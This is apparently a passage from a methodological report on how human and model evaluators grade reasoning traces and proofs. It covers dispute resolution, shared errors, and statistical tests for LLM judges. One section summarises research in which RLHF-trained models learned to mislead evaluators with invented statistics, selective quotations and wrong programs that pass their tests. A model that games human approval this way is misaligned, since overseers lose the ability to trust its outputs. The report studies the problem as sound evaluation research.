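If the more stubborn evaluator wins regardless of who is right, discussion settles 50% of disputes correctly and the error rate stays at 20%. If discussion settles 80% correctly, the error rate falls to 10.4%, the same as when a third evaluator of equal skill casts the deciding vote. Discussion is therefore more accurate than a third evaluator only if it settles more than 80% of disputes correctly.

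Evaluators seem able to settle a dispute through discussion when it is about an overlooked error, as most disputes in the Open Proof Corpus were. If one evaluator has noticed a wrong sign in step 4, the other can check it in seconds. But when evaluators differ over how much detail a proof needs, neither can show that the other is wrong.

Essays contain few errors that one reader can prove to another, and discussion between readers has done little to improve scoring. Lindhardsen (2020), in *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment*, describes a 2005 study by Johnson and colleagues that compared discussed scores and averaged scores with those of an expert committee. The two methods came about equally close to the experts' overall scores. Discussion did slightly better on content and organisation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ahmadi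 cites two other studies. One found that discussion made scores only minimally more precise, and the other found it unsatisfactory for resolving differing scores.

Discussion may correct some kinds of error better than others. *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* (Trace, Janssen and Meier, 2017) analysed 524 scores from a university's English placement exam. Negotiation greatly reduced raters' biases toward particular criteria and test takers but did not change their overall severity. Similarly, discussion might correct an evaluator's unfair treatment of geometry proofs without making a harsh evaluator more lenient.

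In a 2006 experiment on rating job performance, people who discussed what they had seen remembered it better than a control group, and ratings became more accurate after groups reached a consensus. The memory benefit is probably smaller for reasoning traces, since evaluators can reread them.

### Who gives way

Lindhardsen recorded 20 experienced examiners in Denmark as they agreed on scores for English essays. Each of the ten pairs scored 15 essays independently on a ten-point scale and then met to discuss them. Their initial scores differed on 80 of the 150 essays. They chose the midpoint for 15 of these, and for the other 65 one examiner moved further from their initial score than the other did. This was often unavoidable, because most of the differences were only one point and the scale had no half points.

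In six of the ten pairs, the final score was closer to the quieter examiner's original score more often than to the partner's. One examiner did about two thirds of the talking but prevailed on only two essays, while his partner prevailed on four.

In the most uneven pair, one examiner prevailed nine times and the other once. This could reflect pressure to conform, better arguments from the first examiner, or luck. If a coin toss had settled each dispute, there would still have been up to a one in five chance that at least one of the ten pairs split this unevenly.

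In 95% of the disputed cases, the examiners thought the joint score was more accurate than their own. Lindhardsen had no expert scores to check this against, and warns that people who do this work for a living may want to defend it. The examiners' confidence is therefore weak evidence that discussion makes scores more accurate.

None of these studies varied the participants' seniority or whether they saw each other's scores before forming a view, so they can't show how often people defer to rank or how strongly the first score mentioned pulls the final one towards it (anchoring). Sevgi-Sole and Ünaldı note in *Rater Negotiation Scheme* that the way raters negotiate has received little attention, although many testing programmes rely on it. Experiments with crowd workers are more encouraging. *Judgment Sieve* cites several in which reflection or live debate resolved disagreements, though resolving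 a disagreement doesn't guarantee the right label. It also cautions that the right form of debate depends on the people and the task.

Some precautions against deference take little effort. Evaluators can write down their labels and reasons before they meet, the junior person can speak first, and either can send the case to an adjudicator instead of giving in. The team can also record who gives in. If it is nearly always the same evaluator, an expert should check some of those cases.

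Discussion may be more useful for training raters than for resolving disputed scores. Ahmadi had five doctoral students score 15 recordings of spoken English, discuss other recordings in three sessions, and then score the original 15 again. Afterwards they scored faster and more confidently, and a Rasch analysis showed improvements in severity and consistency. The study had no control group and used the same recordings both times, so practice may explain some of these changes.

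The students discussed every score, including those they agreed on, and found that they had sometimes given the same score for different reasons. For example, two students gave a speaker a 3, one because the speaker wasn't fluent enough and the other because the speaker had too few ideas. Two evaluators can likewise both call a proof flawed, one because of step 4 and the other because of step 9. Comparing their reasons would show that each had accepted a step the other thought was wrong.

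### Joint review and new rules

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used joint review to define labels for reasoning traces in which models comply with harmful requests. Annotators gave each sentence one of 16 labels, some of which depend on what comes later in the trace. For example, a warning that an activity is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it goes on to help.

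Eight annotators, in two groups of four, independently labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. The annotators and researchers then reviewed the disagreements together, refined the definitions and wrote rules for telling similar labels apart. A majority vote determined the final labels.

These rules affected the whole benchmark, because a language model used the definitions and examples from the human labels to label all 56,931 sentences. If the group had settled a borderline case badly, the model could have repeated the mistake hundreds of times. But the labelling cost only $22.38, so the team could afford to relabel everything after changing a rule.

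The kappa values date from before the review, so they don't show whether the new rules are easier to apply. Kakkar and colleagues also found that each of the 16 labels was about as common in the human labeling as in the machine labeling. This comparison helps detect large systematic shifts, but two sets of labels can have the same overall proportions and still differ on many individual sentences.

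### Cases that should stay unresolved

Some disputes have no right answer, even though an adjudicator can always pick a label. This can happen, for example, when a task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats such disagreement as signal rather than noise and recommends recording and analysing it.

A trace can also be impossible to settle because the question is faulty or because two labels in the rubric both fit. SafeTutors handles these two cases differently. In 57 of 1,500 items, the labels from two stages of the project contradicted each other, and a senior researcher looked for the reason. The researcher removed 21 items because the question didn't test the intended risk. The other 36 had a valid question that fitted more than one category, so they stayed in the benchmark with a flag instead of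 being forced into one category, and users can choose whether to include them.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) excludes outputs from its headline figures when its panel of language models doesn't reach a majority label. The benchmark tests whether AI agents notice risks while carrying out tasks. The panel sorts each agent's next action into one of six types, such as asking for confirmation, proposing an alternative or refusing.

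Leaving out messages that split the judges is reasonable, because an agent may ask for confirmation and propose an alternative in the same message, while under the rubric judges label only the dominant strategy. Judges who disagree about such a message may all have read it correctly. But the number left out should be reported next to the main result, as it should when a panel discards disputed traces.

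For reasoning traces, an adjudicator could have a third option, "unresolved", and be required to give a reason for choosing it, so that the team knows whether to fix the problem or the rubric. If the adjudicator can't tell whether a step is valid, another expert or a formal proof checker may be able to, and the trace should stay out of any gold-standard set until the question is settled.

### Should a project publish every label?

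*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that projects shouldn't reduce several labels to one for subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech. The annotators whose experience is most relevant to a remark may be a small minority, so a majority vote tends to discard their view. Older adults, for example, can see remarks about ageing differently from the mostly younger people who do crowd work. The paper proposes training a model to predict each annotator's label separately, so that it can also show where people are likely to disagree.

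Whether a deduction is valid doesn't depend on how many evaluators accept it. If seven of ten evaluators accept a proof and three point out that it divides by zero, the proof is wrong, and it would be a mistake to treat the 70% as a measure of its soundness. A reward model trained on vote shares would learn to score this proof 0.7 out of 1, and a model trained with that reward model would get most of the available reward for an error that most evaluators miss.

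This reply is convincing for soundness, but it isn't a reason to leave out the individual labels. A seven-to-three split shows that the flaw is hard to see, which helps a team choose traces for testing automated graders or training new evaluators. The original labels also let others check the adjudicator's decisions. If the adjudicator in this example had sided with the seven, others could still have found the three objections in the published labels.

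When evaluators disagree about whether an argument is clear or persuasive, the split may be the most accurate result available. If half of a group of competent readers find an argument clear and half don't, labeling it "clear" loses information about the argument. Many rubrics cover soundness and clarity on the same form. If evaluators record the two separately, a project can adjudicate soundness and report the spread of answers on clarity.

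## When evaluators agree and are wrong

Adjudicators usually see only disputed traces, so when both evaluators make the same error, it enters the final data without review. Shared errors can also make the evaluators look much more accurate than they are.

### What 90.4% agreement can hide

In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. The project's estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that 5% of proofs contain a flaw that every judge misses, and that judges make independent errors on the rest with probability p. Two judges always agree on the first group, so

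0.904 = 0.05 + 0.95 × ((1 − p)² + p²)

This gives p = 5.3%. Each judge's overall error rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10

That is twice the original estimate, with exactly the same agreement.

| Proofs with a flaw that every judge misses | Agreement | Error rate of each judge | Wrong labels among those on which two judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
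| 5% | 90.4% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 15.1% | 11.4% |

Double-grading more proofs would not show which of the four rows is right, because all of them have the same level of agreement. A third judge would not help either, because that judge would miss the same flaws.

The shared errors would also all be among the proofs labelled correct, because a proof with a missed flaw gets that label. Judges called 43% of the proofs correct, so if 5% of all proofs contained a missed flaw, those proofs would make up about 12% of the ones labelled correct.

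### Persuasive wording

Evaluators can make the same mistake because a trace is written persuasively, and training can encourage such writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's judgements, so the language model is rewarded for whatever evaluators tend to approve, including wrong answers that look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one based on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded a program if it passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot had checked programs with a few simple tests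 of their own.

The researchers then gave 35 people from the freelance site Upwork three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
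|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF raised approval but barely made the outputs more correct. Evaluators used the full three minutes for questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, too many for a few gullible people to be responsible. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

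After RLHF, the question-answering model backed wrong answers with convincing invented statistics, selective quotations and consistent arguments. Before RLHF, it had sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Incorrect programs also became harder to read after RLHF, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Such errors can raise agreement. With the general reward, two evaluators judging independently would give the same verdict on 50% of wrong answers before RLHF (0.467² + 0.533²) and on 58% afterwards (0.702² + 0.298²). The share of wrong answers that both approve would rise from 22% to 49%. For the programs, by the same calculation, agreement would fall from 58% to 50%. Accuracy fell in both cases, so a change in agreement doesn't reliably show whether evaluators are getting better.

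These models are long out of date, and specialists who spend 90 minutes on a proof should be harder to fool than people with three minutes. Some current models also rarely present a false argument as a proof. BrokenArXiv, part of the MathArena platform, tests models by giving them false mathematical statements to prove. Dekoninck and colleagues found that none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August 2026 edition contained a supposed proof. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model they tested, still sometimes produces one.

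### A correct final answer

Evaluators may check a trace's steps less critically when they see that it reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues' evaluators judged a set of traces that all had correct final answers, and when one evaluator called a trace flawed, another agreed only about 40% of the time. If there were no false alarms and evaluators overlooked flaws independently, each evaluator found 40% of the flaws. Two evaluators together would then miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of them, and about one trace in ten would contain a flaw that neither noticed. False alarms would make this estimate too high, while flaws that are hard for everyone to spot would make it too low.

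Errors behind right answers are often subtle, so the calculation doesn't show that the correct answers caused the oversights. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show two groups the same flawed steps, followed by the right answer for one group and a wrong answer for the other.

Experts reject many proofs that reach the correct final answer, as the Open Proof Corpus judges did with o3's. The judges therefore didn't accept a proof just because its answer was right, but the results don't show how many flawed proofs they accepted.

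### A shared reference solution

If evaluators work from the same reference solution, they can all repeat its mistakes. Two evaluators who trusted one of the faulty reference answers in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study would agree in rejecting a sound trace. The study tested deliberately false references on language models, so it doesn't show how often they would mislead people.

Automated graders seem to depend heavily on references. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave several language models a reference solution and had them grade olympiad proofs. The best cheap models matched human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as two expensive ones. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which models graded without a reference, and there the cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the leading ones. Grayzel's explanation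 is that a reference leaves the grader less to work out. If so, a mistake in the reference would probably mislead strong and weak graders alike.

One safeguard is to let evaluators challenge the reference. Judges in the Open Proof Corpus could mark a problem or its official solution as malformed, and the team could then remove it.

### A shared model-written summary

For most of the Open Proof Corpus project, judges had o4-mini's summaries of possible problems in the proofs. Two judges who relied on the same summary could both miss a problem it left out. Evaluators who secretly consult the same chatbot could also make the same mistakes.

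Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own, and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. As a precaution, they left the summaries out of experiments where a language model chose which of several proofs to submit.

The test could have missed a modest effect. Suppose o4-mini matched the judges on 85% of proofs, and the judges graded 500 proofs before the change and 4,500 after it. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3 percentage points. The test could easily miss a real shift of 2 points, or 90 of the 4,500 later verdicts.

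The proofs also changed during the project. The team added harder problems when models did too well on national competitions, and it replaced one of the models that wrote the proofs. If o4-mini judged harder proofs less accurately, its agreement with the judges could have fallen while the summaries were raising it.

The judges said the summaries made them more accurate, but their agreement with o4-mini did not change. If they had caught more of the errors that o4-mini also noticed, agreement should have risen. This suggests either that the summaries had little effect or that several effects cancelled out.

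Randomly assigning judges to two groups would give a clearer answer. Half would see a summary and half would not, and all would grade the same proofs containing known errors. The summaries would leave out some of those errors, so the team could measure whether judges who saw a summary missed the omitted errors more often.

### Reasoning that evaluators cannot follow

Evaluators may also agree because none of them can check the argument. The passages in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take 15 minutes, but evaluators had three. Even before RLHF, they approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the evaluators' errors were probably due more to lack of time than to lack of ability.

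In specialised subjects, extra time may not be enough. About 16% of the problems in the Open Proof Corpus were at undergraduate level, and the team assigned these only to judges qualified to grade them. Judges could also decline a proof that was too complex or convoluted, but this option protects the labels only when judges recognise that they can't grade the proof reliably. Two judges who pass every proof in which they find no error will agree on a flawed proof if both miss its errors.

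Even experts can share a false belief. Some of the false statements in BrokenArXiv are conjectures that recent papers disproved. Before the disproof, an expert who expected such a conjecture to be true might have judged a claimed proof of it too leniently.

### Checks that do not depend on agreement

A team can measure shared oversights directly by taking 100 proofs that it knows are right, inserting one error into each, and mixing them into the ordinary work. If two evaluators each miss 20 of the errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss about four of the same errors. If both miss 12, the extra eight suggest that some errors are hard for everyone. With 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the share that both miss would still be wide, at about 7% to 20%.

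Inserted errors may be easier to find than errors a model makes on its own, because inserted errors clash with the correct text around them. When a model makes a mistake while writing a proof, the rest of the proof often fits the mistake.

Using claims that were later refuted avoids this problem. The first editions of BrokenArXiv used true statements that a model had altered to make them false. Since August 2026, the benchmark has used claims that a recent paper refutes. Any claimed proof of such a statement must be wrong, so the grader doesn't need to verify the mathematics. A team could test its evaluators on a mix of these claimed proofs and sound ones. It would know which proofs were wrong even if nobody had found the flaws, so the test could include flaws that experts usually miss. But the flawed proofs might have to come from weaker models, since the best ones now rarely claim to have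 proved a false statement. The method also can't show whether evaluators notice bad reasoning in support of a true statement.

Formal proof checking removes human judgement from the verification itself. In MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark, models write proofs in the formal language Lean, and a program checks that the proofs are valid and that the model hasn't changed the statement. A person experienced in Lean still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original paper's claim. Coverage is also incomplete, since the best model in Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison solved 47.2% of the 53 problems in the September 2026 edition, although reviewers had kept only statements whose proofs could reasonably be formalised. Even when a formal proof shows that a statement is true, a separate proof in ordinary prose may be unsound.

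Stronger experts can reread a sample of the traces that evaluators agreed on, as recommended earlier. This works for any kind of reasoning, including financial or legal analysis that no program can check. But flawed reasoning can persuade experts too. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's outputs may be misled in the same way as their evaluators.

### Testing whether a model can replace an evaluator

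Developers usually validate an automated grader by comparing it with human labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model is an acceptable substitute for one more person. It needs at least three evaluators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For reasoning traces, it works like this:

1. Leave out one evaluator, say C. For each trace, calculate what share of the remaining evaluators gave the same label as C, and what share gave the same label as the model.
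2. Find the proportion of traces on which the model matches the others at least as well as C does, and the proportion on which C matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than C's proportion minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the evaluators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
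4. Repeat this for every evaluator, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the evaluators.

Suppose three experts label 100 traces, and the model and expert C are each compared with the other two experts. The model and C match those experts equally well on 80 traces, the model does better on 6, and C does better on 14. The model therefore does at least as well as C on a proportion of 0.86, and C does at least as well as the model on 0.94. The gap is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.044. Because this gap is 2.7 standard errors below the allowance of 0.2, the model counts as beating C, even though C did better more than twice as often. With an allowance of 0.1, it would not. A project should therefore choose and justify the allowance before seeing the results.

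Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible model under this test always copies the majority vote or, for numerical scores, gives the evaluators' average. A model that copies the majority repeats every mistake that most evaluators make.

Suppose the three experts agree on all 100 traces, and two automated graders each differ from them on ten. The first grader found ten flaws that all the experts missed. The second marked every trace as sound and missed ten flaws that all the experts found. Both graders get the same result and pass with an allowance of 0.2. If the experts had missed flaws in 15 traces, a grader that found every flaw would fail.

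The second grader passes because most traces are sound. Calderon and colleagues describe a similar case, in which 89% of the majority scores for the consistency of summaries were 5. They note that a model giving only 5s would pass, and suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. With that weighting, the 10 flawed traces together would count as much as the 90 sound ones, and the second grader would fail.

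The test can also use gold labels instead of the other evaluators' labels, with an allowance of zero. It then measures whether the model is more accurate than each person. This version is better for reasoning traces, provided that the gold labels come from planted errors or another check that doesn't depend on agreement.

### A version for projects with changing evaluators

The original test requires the same evaluators to label every item, which is rarely practical for long proofs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if the replacement probably doesn't increase disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people,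 disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel needs an alpha of at least 0.56.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With each model's best prompting method, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations (47.3%). The test worked well on an image dataset that had independent gold labels, where it passed eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

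However, the people in that dataset were right 94% of the time, and identifying an object in a picture is much easier than checking a proof. None of the 20 datasets involved checking proofs. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human evaluators. When they simulated a bias common to both, models that were noisier than the people still passed less than 5% of the time, but a careful model with the same bias as the evaluators would keep agreement high.

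### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Dekoninck and colleagues compared the language model that scores BrokenArXiv with a human annotator on 100 randomly chosen responses. The two agreed on 95, and when the team reviewed the other five, it found that three were human mistakes. If the remaining two were the model's mistakes and the 95 matching labels were right, the model was correct on 98 responses and the person on 97. Treating the human labels as correct would then have put the model's error rate at 5% instead of 2%.

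The difference between 98 and 97 is far too small to show that the model is better. The published account mentions a review of only the disagreements, so any shared mistakes would have remained hidden. The task was also fairly easy, because the model only had to classify what each response claimed, not find a flaw in a proof.

Shared errors can make a better grader look worse. Return to the case in which every judge misses a flaw in 5% of proofs and each judge is wrong about 10% of the time:

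| | Correct labels | Labels that match one human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 100% | 89.9% |
| Grader that misses only the shared flaws | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Second human judge | 89.9% | 90.4% |

Measured by agreement with the judges, the perfect grader appears slightly worse than a second human, while a grader that makes the judges' shared mistakes appears clearly better than either. A developer who chose the grader with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that makes those mistakes over the perfect one.

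Grayzel's study shows how hard it can be to tell whether humans or models are right when they disagree. In one setup, a proof passed only if three cheap language models all passed it. This rule matched human pass-or-fail decisions on 879 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the 121 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and agreed with the humans on 22 and with the models on 18. If GPT-5.5 was always right and the sample was typical, nearly 60 of the disputes were human errors, and the rule was about 94% accurate rather than 88%.

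Grayzel concludes, more cautiously, that the disagreements were not mostly clear-cut mistakes by the models. Some came from the scoring scale. The pass mark was 6 out of 7, and the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the humans failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5, which the models could not give. Nobody regraded the 879 proofs on which humans and models agreed, so the study can't show how often both were wrong.

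### What human labels are still needed for

People still have to decide what the rubric means, even when a stronger grader applies it. In Grayzel's disputed proofs, GPT-5.5's verdict often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

Human judgements are also necessary when the aim is to learn what people think, such as whether they find an argument clear or persuasive. No formal proof or later discovery can replace their opinions on this. But pooling those opinions can hide differences between groups. On one dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed their test with all evaluators combined, but only one of the four passed in each of 13 demographic groups separately.

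A grader also needs a new human check when the material changes, because Omar and colleagues found that success depended more on the dataset than on the model or prompt. For soundness, experts' time is probably better spent on planted errors and traces that everyone has passed than on another round of ordinary double grading.
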